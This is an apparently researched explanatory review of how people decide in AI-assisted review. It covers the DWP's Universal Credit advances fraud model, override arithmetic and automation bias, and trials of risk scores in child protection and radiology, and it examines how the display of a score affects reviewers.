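# How training, interface design and workload affect human decisions in AI-assisted review

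## What is AI-assisted review, and what makes a reviewer's decision good?

In AI-assisted review, a model scores a case or recommends what to do with it, and a person makes the decision. Benefit agencies and banks use it to look for fraud, hospitals to read scans, child-protection services to sort incoming reports, and some courts to inform bail decisions. Here, *reviewer* means anyone who makes the decision after seeing the model's output, such as a caseworker, radiologist or judge.

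AI-assisted review suits organisations that have more cases than staff to examine them, and it relies on people to catch the model's mistakes. Whether they do depends on more than the model. In *Bias in the Loop*, an article on fraud detection in US federal agencies, Ugale (2026) separates flaws in the model from the habits of the examiners who act on its scores, and argues that agencies should treat those habits as a design problem. An agency can test its model thoroughly and still know little about the decisions its examiners make.

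### One request, from data to decision

People who apply for Universal Credit, Britain's main working-age benefit, can ask for an advance while they wait for their first payment. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) paid 1.4 million advances in 2024–25, worth £0.8 billion. Since May 2022 it has used a machine-learning model to check requests for fraud. The National Audit Office, the UK's public spending watchdog, describes the process in *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025), and the DWP describes it in *Universal Credit Advances Model*, its public record of the tool.

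The model learns from past claims and their outcomes which features of a request tend to go with fraud. When a new request arrives, the model gives it a *score*. A score is a number or band that usually estimates risk, and here it is the probability that the request is fraudulent. The department has set a *threshold*, the score above which the system flags a case for review or action. Requests below the threshold can go straight to payment unless another fraud check stops them. If a request scores above it, payment pauses and the case joins a queue for a caseworker, who looks at all the available information and approves or declines the request. The claimant can appeal. The outcome is then used as new training data for the model.

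The caseworker sees unusually little information. The referral carries no risk rating and no sign that a model produced it, and the department mixes in control cases so that a case's presence in the queue is weaker evidence of guilt. Other organisations design the interface differently and show reviewers a percentage or a coloured band. Some add an *explanation*, which is material shown with a score to describe why the model gave it. Others use *cognitive forcing*, a design that makes reviewers think before they can accept the model's answer, for instance by requiring them to commit to their own answer first.

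Training also affects this stage of the process by shaping what a reviewer does with the information on the screen. The department's record lists required training as "N/A". This may be less negligent than it looks, because there is little to teach about a tool whose output the caseworker never sees, and caseworkers may still receive general training in fraud work.

*Review capacity* is the number of reviewer hours available in a period for examining cases at the required depth. It limits how many cases can be reviewed, and a lower threshold sends more cases to the same people. The department's larger programme of checks on existing claims, Targeted Case Review, illustrates the staffing involved. According to the National Audit Office, it began with seven agents in February 2022, involved 3,100 of the department's staff by April 2024, and by January 2025 also had around 2,600 full-time equivalent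 agents from a contractor.

The department's use of models is still changing. It said in an October written answer, published in the UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), that it does not use AI to refer claims directly for fraud investigation. This is consistent with the advances model, which sends requests for advances to be checked before they are paid. A month later, IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported a trial of a model that selects existing claims for review, again with staff making every decision.

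The *base rate* is the share of all cases that truly have the feature the organisation is looking for, and *precision* is the share of flagged cases that have it. A useful model has precision well above the base rate. The Department for Work and Pensions' *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), a fairness assessment of the advances tool, reports that the model was 2.9 times as effective at identifying fraudulent requests as a random sample. If that sample mirrors all requests, a base rate of 1% would mean precision of about 3%, and about 97 of every 100 people flagged would be honest. A base rate of 10% would mean precision of 29%. A reviewer therefore needs to know the base rate as well as the multiple to estimate how many flagged requests are fraudulent.

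Both rates also depend on how reviewers define what they are looking for. Targeted Case Review found that 20% of the claims it examined in 2024–25 were incorrect, compared with 24% in a random sample taken for the national statistics. According to the National Audit Office, the department says the random sample counts any error above 10p, while the targeted reviews look for larger ones. This is plausible, but it leaves unknown whether targeting would do better than random selection if both used the same definition. The National Audit Office's *Report on Accounts* (2026) puts Universal Credit overpayments at 8.5% of spending on the benefit in 2025–26, but that figure can't be compared with these rates because it is a share of money, not of claims.

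### Four outcomes

An *override* is a reviewer's decision that differs from the model's recommendation. A yes/no decision, such as paying or refusing, has four possible results.

| | Reviewer follows | Reviewer overrides |
|---|---|---|
| **Model right** | Right decision | Wrong decision (*under-reliance*) |
| **Model wrong** | Wrong decision (*over-reliance*) | Right decision |

Unlike anything in the table, *automation bias* is a tendency. It leads people to accept automated output without enough scrutiny, and over-reliance is the result. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025), a review of 35 studies, divides the resulting mistakes into errors of commission, where someone acts on bad advice without checking it, and errors of omission, where someone fails to act because the system raised no alarm. Earlier reviews that it draws on attribute the bias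 to mental load and the difficulty of checking the system's output. They also found that the more accurate a system is, the more people trust it and the less they check.

Over-reliance can happen without automation bias, because a reviewer may study the file carefully and independently reach the same wrong conclusion as the model. To isolate the model's influence, researchers therefore need to know what people would have decided without it. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), a study of court judgments against defendants who did not respond to a claim, counts over-reliance only where assisted reviewers followed a wrong recommendation and unassisted reviewers got the same point right. By that count, over-reliance affected few cases for each legal requirement, and assisted reviewers caught most of the AI's mistakes.

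*AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) studied the same thing by recording changes of mind. In trivia tournaments, 23 experienced players, working in teams, agreed on an answer, saw suggestions from two AI teammates, then gave a final answer. Across 1,440 decisions about whether to adopt a suggestion, teams gave up a right answer for a wrong AI suggestion in 1.7% of opportunities and failed to adopt a correct one in 3.9%. The second rate, under-reliance, rose to 64.5% when one of the AI teammates happened to agree with the team's own wrong answer. An AI's agreement could therefore entrench a human mistake even among motivated experts, in an easier setting than a caseworker's.

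A deeper objection to the whole table is that it judges reviewers with hindsight. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) points out that a reviewer can only estimate how likely the model is to be right and compare that with their own chance of being right unaided. Suppose the model is right nine times in ten on a certain kind of case and the reviewer seven in ten, with nothing in the file to show which cases are the exceptions. Following the model is then the sensible policy, but it will still produce "over-reliance" one time in ten. The usual definition also treats such a case the same as one where the reviewer and the model were equally likely to be right, although the choice mattered far less there. The objection is sound. Over-reliance is still worth counting, because someone bears the consequences of each wrong decision, but the count does not show how much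 of it a better reviewer could have avoided.

### When a reviewer improves on the model

The four outcomes lead to a simple rule. Let *a* be the model's accuracy, the share of its recommendations that are right. In a yes/no decision, overriding a wrong recommendation always gives the right answer, and overriding a right one always gives the wrong answer. The reviewer's net gain over the model alone is therefore:

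net gain = (1 − *a*) × override rate when the model is wrong − *a* × override rate when the model is right

In an invented set of 2,000 cases, the model gets 1,700 right, so *a* is 0.85. One reviewer overrides 5% of the right recommendations, which introduces 85 errors, and 40% of the 300 wrong ones, which corrects 120. The result is 1,735 right decisions, 35 more than the model alone. A second reviewer also overrides 5% of the right recommendations but only 20% of the wrong ones. This reviewer introduces 85 errors and corrects 60, ending with 1,675 right decisions, 25 fewer than the model alone.

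The colleague was four times as likely to override a wrong recommendation as a right one, which shows real discernment, but right recommendations were so much more common that the overrides still introduced more errors than they corrected. For overrides to improve overall accuracy, the ratio of the two override rates has to exceed *a* ÷ (1 − *a*), where *a* is the accuracy of the recommendations. That threshold is about 5.7 at 85% accuracy and 19 at 95%. With a 95% accurate model, a reviewer who still overrode 5% of right recommendations would introduce 95 errors in 2,000 cases, and would have to correct 95 of the model's 100 errors to break even.

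A manager also can't tell which reviewer helped from the total number of overrides, which was 205 for the first reviewer above and 145 for the second. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives the extreme case, in which a model is right two-thirds of the time and people follow it two-thirds of the time. Final accuracy can then be anything from 33.3% to 100%, depending entirely on which recommendations they reject.

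When there are more than two possible answers, an override can replace one error with another, so the rule should count only overrides that reach the right answer as gains. The rule also needs care when reviewers see only flagged cases. If every flag counts as a recommendation to refuse, *a* is the precision of the flags, which may be very low. In Targeted Case Review, about four in five of the claims examined were not found to be incorrect, so a reviewer who treated each flag as a verdict would have been wrong most of the time. A flag in such a system is better understood as a recommendation to look, and most of the reviewer's work is clearing people.

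Enthusiasts for human–AI teams hope for *complementarity*, in which person and model together do better than either alone. Beating the model meets only half of this standard, because the reviewer must also do better than they would have unaided. If the first reviewer would have got 1,600 cases right unaided, then getting 1,735 right with the model is complementarity. If they would have got 1,760 right, using the model made their decisions worse. The second reviewer's 1,675 might be a large improvement on their unaided work, but it is still below the model's score.

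Complementarity does occur. In the study of default judgments, assisted reviewers generally did better than either unassisted reviewers or the AI, and the trivia teams also beat both humans and AI working alone. But people tend to miss some of the available gain. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) analysed ten datasets in which the AI was right 77% of the time. Correct advice helped more than incorrect advice hurt, yet people seldom changed their minds when correct advice contradicted them. In that analysis, decisions were better when an independent person settled disagreements between the human and the AI than when the human received the AI's advice.

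A more accurate model may not fix this. *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?* (2020) argues that a model's accuracy matters to the team only in cases where the person is likely to accept its answer. Extra accuracy adds little when the reviewer will work through the case anyway, so a model with a lower overall score can help the team more if it is more accurate on the cases people leave to it.

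### What accuracy leaves out

The net-gain rule counts all errors equally, but in most real settings some errors do more harm than others. Wrongly refusing an advance can leave a household without money for weeks, while wrongly paying one costs the public a few hundred pounds on average. Suppose an organisation decides that a wrongful refusal is four times as bad as a wrongful payment. If the 60 cases rescued by the reviewer in the earlier example were honest claimants whom the model would have refused, and the 85 spoiled cases were fraudulent requests that the reviewer let through, the reviewer prevented 240 units of harm and caused 85. The overrides improved the result even though they lowered accuracy. If the reviewer had instead stopped 60 fraudulent payments and refused 85 honest claimants, the overrides would have prevented 60 units of harm and caused 340.

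A referral for review takes up people's time even if the reviewer then decides correctly. The Department for Work and Pensions found in its fairness assessment that the model was 2.8 times as likely to refer claimants aged 55 to 65 as those aged 35 to 44, although the older group's referrals were only 0.58 times as likely to end in refusal. The typical delay for an approved request was one day, but the National Audit Office notes that a referral also obliges claimants to find and supply more evidence.

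The law may also require a reviewer to weigh things that the model does not predict. A risk score in a criminal court might estimate the chance of another arrest, while a judge passing sentence has to consider the gravity of the offence. The National Audit Office explains that the department classes a benefit overpayment as fraud when it suspects fraudulent intent, and as claimant error when it believes there was none, so the same undeclared earnings can be either. A model may be good at finding wrong payments but provide little evidence of the claimant's intent, which the reviewer has to judge.

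*Consistency*, a separate quality, is the degree to which different reviewers, or one reviewer at different times, decide similar cases the same way. Equally accurate reviewers can still be inconsistent. If two reviewers each get 1,735 of the same 2,000 cases right and their errors never overlap, they disagree on 530 cases, more than a quarter of the total. For those claimants, the outcome depends on which reviewer gets the case. Perfect consistency does not guarantee good decisions either, since a whole office can achieve it by agreeing with a bad model.

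### The cases nobody learns about

In live review, often nobody knows the right answer, although everything so far has assumed that somebody does. If a fraudulent request scores below the threshold and no other check catches it, the money is paid out and the fraud may never be discovered. Only investigated cases have known outcomes, and the model's scores strongly influence which cases are investigated. This missing-outcome problem makes a model's misses much harder to see than its false alarms.

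In its fairness assessment, the Department for Work and Pensions counts a flagged case as correctly referred if a caseworker went on to refuse payment. If caseworkers deferred to the model completely and refused every request it flagged, its measured precision would be 100%, and their over-reliance would not show up in the statistics. Review outcomes also feed back into the model, so it can learn to repeat caseworkers' mistakes. Appeals may correct some of these errors, but only for people who appeal.

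The department's main defence is to also send caseworkers a random sample of low-risk requests, which helps it find some of the fraud that scores below the threshold. Hiding the scores helps too. If caseworkers cannot tell which requests the model flagged, their errors should affect both groups in roughly the same way, so the comparison between the groups is more trustworthy than either rate alone. The sample does not provide an independent check on caseworkers' decisions, because the same kind of human judgment decides every case in it.

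Considerable uncertainty remains about how many advance requests are fraudulent. Schofield (2025), the department's most senior official, told MPs by letter in *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing* that the department has no formal programme of random enquiries to measure the proportion. It infers the level of fraud from wider statistics, and its estimate for 2024–25 ranges from £0 to £60 million. Over three years, the model led directly to caseworkers rejecting about 7,000 requests, worth less than £5 million, though not all of these were necessarily fraudulent.

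Researchers often avoid this problem by giving reviewers old cases with settled answers, but decisions on those cases lack real consequences. An organisation can do something similar in live work by adding *seeded cases*, which have known right answers, to the queue to measure how reviewers perform. Without some such method, it cannot fill in the terms of the net-gain rule or tell whether a low override rate means that reviewers are agreeing with a good model or have stopped checking a bad one.

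## Do professionals decide better when they are given a model's score?

An experiment can test for complementarity only if it measures people alone, the model alone and the two together. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, collected 106 experiments from January 2020 to June 2023 that measured all three. On average, people working with a model did better than people alone, but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the model.

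These differences are measured in Hedges' *g*, roughly the gap between two average results divided by the typical spread of results. Assisted people did better than unaided people by 0.64, but worse than whichever of the person or the model did better alone by 0.23 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). These figures are averages of 370 very different results, so they don't show how often a combination did better than both the person and the model alone.

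The combination fell short by 0.27 on tasks where people had to choose from a fixed set of options, as reviewers usually do. It came out ahead by 0.19 when they had to create something, such as a text or an image, but with only 34 results this lead could easily be chance.

Relative skill mattered more. When people were better than the model, the combination beat both, by 0.46, but when the model was better, the combination trailed it by 0.54. One experiment found both patterns using the same interface and a model that was 73% accurate at each task. People who were 55% accurate at spotting fake hotel reviews reached 69% with the model's help, still below the model. People who were 81% accurate at identifying birds reached 90%, better than either alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the model. That is plausible, but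 experiments in which people outperform the model may also differ from the rest in other ways.

Participants in the hotel-review study gained 14 points, more than the bird-watchers did, but still scored four points below the model. If the law requires a person to decide, the gain is the relevant result. The shortfall matters only to an organisation that could let the model decide by itself.

The gap remains with more recent AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI, the kind that produces text or images. Assisted people beat unaided people by 0.53 but trailed the better of person or AI by 0.35, though only 171 of the results allowed the second comparison. The analysis left out simple predictive models, so it bears only indirectly on risk scores. AI agents did most of the paper searches and data extraction, with small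 checks by the researchers. In both syntheses, smaller experiments tended to report larger gains over unaided people, which may mean that small studies with disappointing results went unpublished.

There is less evidence for medicine alone. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, found ten eligible studies of clinicians working with language models. In the two that measured overall diagnostic or management scores, assistance added about 5 percentage points, but the predicted effect in a new setting ranged from a loss of 32 points to a gain of 41. Clinicians can also leave much of a model's help unused. In a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues, described in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), physicians with GPT-4 had a median diagnostic-reasoning score of 76%, compared with 74% for physicians without it and 92% for GPT-4 alone.

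### A randomised trial in child protection

Most of these experiments used test cases, where a wrong answer hurts nobody. Grimon and Mills (2026), in *Better Together?*, studied real decisions in a large Colorado county. Each weekday morning, teams of about five social workers there review reports of suspected child abuse and neglect and decide which families to investigate. The teams have time and staff to investigate only some of the families, and in the study they chose about 30%.

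The model gave each child a score from 1 to 20 for the risk of removal from home into foster care within two years. A score of 15 meant a 14% chance and a score of 20 meant 48%. The model used the family's past contact with child protection and other social services, nearly all of which the workers could look up themselves, but not the new allegation. Before the trial, workers saw examples of why this mattered. A child with no history but a clear allegation of sexual abuse would need an investigation whatever the score, while a child with a long history might not need one if the new report described no abuse or neglect.

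From November 2020 to March 2022, the researchers randomly assigned households to have their scores shown or withheld. The trial covered 4,681 children, and households that were reported again kept their original assignment. Managers encouraged teams to look at the score but did not require it. Teams recorded a score in their notes for at least 73% of the decisions for which one was available.

Child-protection records are a poor measure of success here, because they partly reflect the decisions under study. Grimon and Mills therefore linked the children to statewide hospital records. They combined six types of visit associated with maltreatment, including injuries, substance exposure and avoidable emergency visits, into an index of harm. When teams could see the score, children's later harm was 0.05 standard deviations lower (p = 0.046). Injury admissions fell by 21%, from about 0.17 per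 child to 0.13. The overall investigation rate did not change, so the teams appear to have reduced harm by choosing different families to investigate.

Other results support that reading. Among children the teams decided not to investigate, later harm was 0.06 standard deviations lower when the score was available, which suggests that the teams passed over fewer children in danger. In the families they did visit, investigators also found injuries about 5 percentage points more often, from a base of 6%. For 11% of the children assigned to have a score, workers tried to open it and could not, and those children did no better than the control group.

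Oddly, the teams did not investigate high-scoring children any more often than before. Grimon and Mills propose that because the score summarized the family's history, workers could pay more attention to information the score didn't cover, such as the new allegation and whether the child's situation had changed. When a score was available, the teams' notes were 4.1 percentage points more likely to mention siblings or custody (p = 0.059) and 4.3 points more likely to use words about timing, such as "new" or "prior" (p = 0.039). The benefit was concentrated in complicated cases. Harm fell by about a tenth of a standard deviation in cases where the notes expressed uncertainty, which were about half of the total, and the effect was close to zero in the rest.

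This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence that harm fell. The researchers chose the word groups to match the ways they thought the tool might redirect attention. They also could not rule out that the benefit came from a general reminder to think about family history, which almost any number on the screen might have provided.

The main result also has weaknesses. Its p-value is only just below the usual cut-off of 0.05. The researchers had registered the six types of hospital visit in advance, but not the index that combines them. A simpler measure, the number of hospital visits in any of the six categories, fell by 13% with a p-value of 0.100, and the fall in injury admissions had a p-value of 0.068. The most striking figure, a 60% drop in the share of children in the worst 1% for harm, comes from an analysis they had not registered. All six components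 moved in the right direction, which is reassuring, but a second trial of the same size could easily find no effect.

The findings on inequality are less certain still. Estimated gaps in harm by race, ethnicity, sex and income narrowed by 50% to 80% when teams had the score, but none of these changes was statistically significant. Earlier versions of the paper reported a highly significant joint test, which the researchers now attribute to an error in how a software command handled the data. When teams did not have the score, they investigated Black children with below-median risk 60 percentage points more often than other children with similar scores. This gap largely disappeared when teams had the score, but the trial included only 170 Black children, with as few as 23 in some of the groups behind this comparison.

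The trial showed that assisted teams did better than unassisted ones, but complementarity also requires them to do better than the model alone. The law did not allow the researchers to test this by letting the model decide alone, so they estimated what would have happened if the county had investigated the 30% of children with the highest scores, using assumptions that favoured the model. The assisted teams did slightly better, but the difference could not be distinguished from chance under realistic assumptions about how much an investigation helps. The estimate gives no reason to replace the teams with the model, but it does not prove that the teams do better.

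### Morning and afternoon teams

*Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State* (Haim and Vaithianathan, 2026) found a much smaller effect with a similar tool. The study used a technical accident in a large county in the western United States. After the county introduced the tool in December 2021, its case-management system could display scores in morning meetings but not in afternoon ones. The tool closely resembled the Colorado one, whose development Vaithianathan had led. It gave a score from 1 to 20 for the risk of removal within two years, based on history and not on the current allegation.

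Using about 130,000 records from 2020 to 2023, the researchers report small effects. Teams with access to the score investigated fewer low-risk reports and sent more of the families they pursued to a less intrusive assessment. These effects faded over time, even though teams consulted the score more often. Haim and Vaithianathan suggest that workers had either learned from the model or started to ignore it.

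An accident like this can be nearly as good as a randomised trial, but only if morning and afternoon teams would otherwise have behaved alike, or if researchers know how they differed beforehand. The paper's methods section describes the standard way to account for such differences, called difference-in-differences, which measures how much the gap between morning and afternoon changed after the tool arrived. But according to the paper's discussion of its limitations, the researchers could not do this because the timestamps were too unreliable to show which earlier meetings took place in the morning.

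After the tool arrived, morning teams investigated 48% of reports and afternoon teams 37%, although the average risk score was the same. The tool might have caused some of that 11-point gap, or mornings might always have been different. Schools' reports, for instance, were split between the two sessions differently from medical staff's reports. Statistical controls can adjust for differences that the records capture, but they cannot replace the missing baseline from before the tool arrived.

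Comparing cases where teams looked at the score with cases where they did not is no more reliable, because teams chose when to look. They investigated 46% of the reports for which they used the tool and 39% of the others. The tool may have made them more cautious, but they may also have consulted it when a report already worried them. Within two years, 56% of the children in cases where teams used the tool were reported again, compared with 51% of the others. However, a separate regression in the same paper associates use of the tool with fewer repeat reports.

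The paper is also inconsistent about low-risk reports. Its abstract describes a fall in the investigation rate, but a passage in the results attributes the overall effect to an increase for low-risk and very-low-risk reports. The analysis closest to the morning-and-afternoon comparison, with all controls included, estimates that the rate for very-low-risk reports fell by 3.7 percentage points when the score was available, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out zero. The same analysis estimates that the rate for high-risk reports rose by 8.5 points relative to the rate for very-low-risk reports, which fits poorly with the abstract's statement that effects did not extend to higher risks.

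Haim and Vaithianathan's study is therefore weak evidence either way about whether the tool had much effect. It may not conflict with the Colorado trial, where the overall investigation rate also stayed the same and high scores also did not lead to more investigations. Without hospital records, which Haim and Vaithianathan did not have, Grimon and Mills would have seen almost no effect in Colorado. The Colorado trial also does not settle whether benefits last. Harm fell by similar amounts for children first reported in each of the first three quarters of the trial but not for those in the last quarter, possibly because the researchers had less time to follow them.

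### When the displayed score was wrong

Average effects do not show whether reviewers can catch a bad score. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) examined this question using a software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. The county began showing a risk score to its child-protection hotline staff in August 2016. For some families, the fault fed the model incorrect data, often a zero where the records contained another value. Staff therefore saw scores that differed, usually slightly, from those the model would have given with the correct data.

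The staff responded to the tool, investigating 71% of the reports that received its highest-risk flag, compared with 58% of those that would have received it before the tool arrived. But they did not rely on the score alone. Among reports that displayed a score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher than the one displayed, and about 30% of the rest. Investigators then opened a case for more than half of the families whose displayed score was too low, compared with 15% of the others, so the staff seem to have been right to be more concerned about those families.

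Staff were less good at overriding scores that were too high. The highest-risk flag made an investigation the default, and staff needed a supervisor's approval to close the report. They investigated 66% of all flagged reports and 57% of those flagged by mistake. Some of those families may have needed a visit for other reasons, since even the correct score was only the model's estimate.

This asymmetry may have arisen because staff could still read a family's real history in the county's records when the fault erased part of it from the calculation. De-Arteaga and colleagues think this access was crucial, along with staff having learned the job before there was a score. Staff may not have noticed any errors. They could have listened to the call, read the records and reached their own view, which would agree more closely with the correct score than with the faulty one. The result for the family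 would be the same, but the protection would have come from staff doing the work independently rather than from skill at spotting bad scores.

The study examined past decisions made in ordinary work, so it cannot isolate which of these conditions mattered. It does show that professionals can use a score without deferring to it automatically, in a setting where deliberately displaying false scores would be unethical.

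### Why an accurate model did not help radiologists

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) reports a radiology experiment that is harder to reconcile with the expectation that extra information helps. An earlier version of the paper circulated in 2023, and the algorithm it tested dates from 2019. The researchers recruited 227 professional radiologists to read chest X-rays from 324 past patients. Depending on the experimental condition, the radiologists saw the X-ray alone, with the AI's estimated probabilities of disease, with the patient's clinical history, or with both. The history included the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results, none of which the AI had used.

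The researchers used the average judgment of five experienced chest specialists as the correct answer. By that standard, the AI was more accurate than 78% of the participating radiologists. Yet giving radiologists the AI's predictions did not improve their accuracy on average, while giving them the clinical history did.

The radiologists' estimates moved towards the AI's predictions, but this improved accuracy only in some cases and reduced it in others. Accuracy rose when the AI was very confident and fell when it was uncertain. The predictions also made radiologists more accurate when they were unsure of a case and less accurate when they were already confident.

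Someone who combined the evidence correctly could not be worse off, on average, for having more of it. Agarwal and colleagues therefore modelled how the radiologists departed from that ideal. Odds are the chance that a disease is present divided by the chance that it is absent. In simplified form, the model is:

log(final odds) = *b* × log(strength of the AI's evidence) + *d* × log(own odds)

The strength of the AI's evidence is how many times more likely its prediction would be if the disease were present than if it were absent. In the ideal case, the weights on the AI's evidence (*b*) and the radiologist's own judgment (*d*) are both 1, and the strength is calculated given what the radiologist has already seen. In practice, the radiologists gave the AI too little weight compared with their own judgment (*b* was smaller than *d*), which the researchers call automation neglect. They also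 treated the AI's prediction as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same X-ray.

A professional who treats a model's score as independent evidence can become overconfident if both relied on the same information. Suppose a radiologist sees a shadow and puts the odds of disease at 3 to 1, or 75%. The AI also reports disease, which it is three times as likely to do for patients who have the disease as for those who don't. If the radiologist treats this as independent evidence, the odds triple to 9 to 1, or 90%. But if the AI is mostly responding to the same shadow, then among patients with such a shadow, it might be only 1.2 times as likely to report disease for those who have it as for those who don't. The odds would then rise only to 3.6 to 1, or 78%.

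According to the researchers' analysis, automation neglect alone would only waste some of the AI's value, but double-counting shared evidence can make decisions worse. The participants double-counted even though the researchers had told them that the AI used only the X-ray and had shown them 50 examples of its output. About 60% had also used AI tools for radiology before.

The study used old cases, so no patient depended on the answers, and only some participants had a financial incentive to be accurate. Answers were judged against expert opinion, not confirmed diagnoses, though Agarwal and colleagues report similar results when they constructed this standard in other ways. The finding applies most directly to one algorithm that is now seven years old, but a better algorithm would not by itself correct a mistake in how people combine evidence.

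### What the reviewer can add

A popular explanation for success is that the reviewer has information the model lacks. The Colorado teams had the new allegation, and the Allegheny staff had information from the call, as well as correct records when the model did not. Grimon and Mills even suggest that designers might restrict a model's inputs, provided it stays accurate, so that reviewers keep a clear advantage.

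Extra information can't be the whole explanation, because the radiologists had useful clinical history that the AI lacked, and the AI's predictions still did not help them on average. Extra information may be necessary in many settings, but not in all of them. The bird-watchers saw the same pictures as their model, and being better at the task seems to have been enough.

A better explanation may be that reviewers do well when they can tell which information the score already includes. This was unusually clear in Colorado, where the score summarised the past and the allegation described the present. The score also saved workers a tedious search through old records. A radiologist reading an X-ray with an AI has no comparable way to separate the AI's evidence from their own, and still has to read the image. This explanation would account for the contrast between the two experiments, but neither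 tested it directly. The morning-and-afternoon study should be a useful check, since its teams had the same clear division of information as those in Colorado, but it can't settle the matter because it has flaws and lacks health outcomes.

Another possible explanation is that the Colorado workers discussed each case until they agreed, while the radiologists worked alone. The trial found some evidence that larger teams made fairer decisions with the score, but it could not establish that team size affected children's health. Fraud analysts and judges often decide alone, so results from child-protection meetings may not apply to them.

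In Colorado, only the workers had the text of the allegation, partly because new reports' text never reached the state servers that ran the model. A model that used this text might well be more accurate, but the workers would lose their most obvious contribution and be in a position more like the radiologists'. An agency considering such an upgrade should not assume that a better model will improve its reviewers' decisions.

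When a reviewer and a model rely on much the same evidence, dividing the work between them may be better than combining their opinions on every case. Agarwal and colleagues calculated that most of their cases should go either to the AI alone or to a radiologist without AI, and few to a radiologist with AI. If radiologists combined the evidence correctly, many more cases should go to a radiologist with AI. Pranav Rajpurkar, a co-author of that experiment, and the cardiologist Eric Topol argue for a "division of labor" in a commentary covered in Radiology Business' *Noted scientists urge imaging groups to consider 'division of labor'*. The experimental support is still modest. The 2024 synthesis found only three experiments that assigned separate parts of a task to the person and the model in advance, and their average gain could have been due to chance. In the 2026 synthesis, Vaccaro and colleagues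 found better results where people and AI divided the work, but they caution that the studies may have differed in other ways.

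## Does it matter how the score is displayed?

A model's estimate for a case usually starts as a probability, but the reviewer may see it as a percentage, a rank, a coloured label or several of these. The format can change what people believe about a case. There is less evidence that it changes what they decide, partly because few experiments change only one element of the screen.

### What "15 out of 20" means

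In the Colorado child-protection trial, a team member looked up the scores after someone had read the new allegation aloud. Grimon and Mills describe a screen that listed a score from 1 to 20 for each child and showed the household's highest score most prominently. The bottom-left corner showed the predicted chance of removal, which was under 0.5% at a score of 1, 14% at 15 and 48% at 20. Workers knew that the chance did not rise evenly with the score, but they appear to have discussed only the score.

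The score is a rank, though someone who hears "15 out of 20" could easily think of 75%. Each score covers about a twentieth of the children in the reference group, so a 15 means a higher risk than roughly 70% of them and a lower risk than roughly 25%. Risk also rises unevenly with the score. Going from 1 to 15 adds about 14 percentage points, while going from 15 to 20 adds another 34. The predicted chance at 20 is more than three times that at 15, not a third higher as a worker might assume.

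A rank is still useful to a team that can visit only some families. The Colorado teams investigated about 30% of reports. If scores were evenly spread, the top 30% would be those from 15 upwards, so a team working purely by rank would visit a child who scored 15, even though about 86 in every 100 such children would not enter foster care within two years. The probability is a better guide to whether an investigation is worth the distress it causes a family.

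Ranks also depend on the population being ranked. In Douglas County, another Colorado county with a similar tool, a score of 20 meant a 35% chance of removal rather than 48%. A worker who moved between the two counties would see the same score for quite different risks.

Showing the household's highest score makes sense when the team decides about the whole household, but this score tends to be higher in larger families. If each child had a 25% chance of scoring 16 or more and siblings' scores were unrelated, a family with three children would have a 58% chance that at least one child scored that high. Siblings' scores are usually close together, so the real difference between an only child and a family with three children is smaller. A team comparing families by the displayed score should know that it is the highest in each household.

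The western US county in Haim and Vaithianathan's study used the same 1–20 scale, but the person leading the meeting had a dashboard that added a colour, from green to red, and a label, from "very low" to "very high". The colour and label came from the same model estimate as the score, so they gave the team no new evidence about the family, but they fixed in advance which scores counted as high. That could help a team that finds a score of 15 hard to interpret on its own, or it could discourage the team from asking what probability the label represents. The study compared access to the whole dashboard with no access, so it can't separate the effect of the colour or label from that of the number.

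### The scores that caseworkers ignored

Recordings from Douglas County show how teams talked about such numbers. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, analysed transcripts of 41 meetings covering 207 reports of suspected maltreatment. The county had randomly assigned some teams to use the tool, which showed the score on a dial beside a chart of the predicted removal rate at every score from 1 to 20.

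Workers paid attention to very high and very low scores and ignored those in the middle. One called a 12 "a very neutral number" and didn't know what it meant. Another said middling scores were useless because the team had to either investigate the report or close it.

In one difficult case, a team that could not decide whether to investigate looked up the score and found an 8. A worker said this was probably how they were feeling too: "It's like, eh?" But in Douglas County at the time, a score below 9 meant less than a 5% chance of removal within two years. The team may have read a score near the middle of the scale as a near-even chance, when the model's estimate was low. Knowing the probability would not have settled the case, because the model had not used the new allegation, but the score was more informative than they thought.

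Nobody questioned a score that matched the team's view, but workers usually explained away one that didn't, often by saying that the model put too much weight on the family's history. Some teams guessed the score before looking. One worker guessed 8, learned that the score was 15, and stuck with 8. Eiermann and colleagues found only two cases in which a score changed the decision. In both, the team had planned to close a report but pursued it because the score was high (16 in one case, 20 in the other).

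The researchers also found no statistical relationship between the scores and the teams' decisions (p = 0.72). This fits the transcripts but does not prove that the scores had no influence, which would require a comparison with teams that could not see them. Eiermann and colleagues cite such a comparison from the wider Douglas County trial, where teams with the tool were slightly more likely to investigate high-risk reports and no less likely to close low-risk ones. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026), a randomised evaluation in Northampton County, similarly found that giving supervisors a score increased foster-care placements and services for the children at highest predicted risk, with little change for the rest.

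The Colorado trial fits this pattern less well. Its teams did not investigate high-scoring children more often, and most of the benefit came in cases where the teams expressed uncertainty in their notes, the kind of case in which Douglas County workers found middling scores frustrating. Experience may explain some of the difference, since the Douglas County recordings began soon after the tool arrived and some workers admitted that they had not read the training materials. The workers there also knew that researchers were recording them, which may have made them more likely to defend their own judgment.

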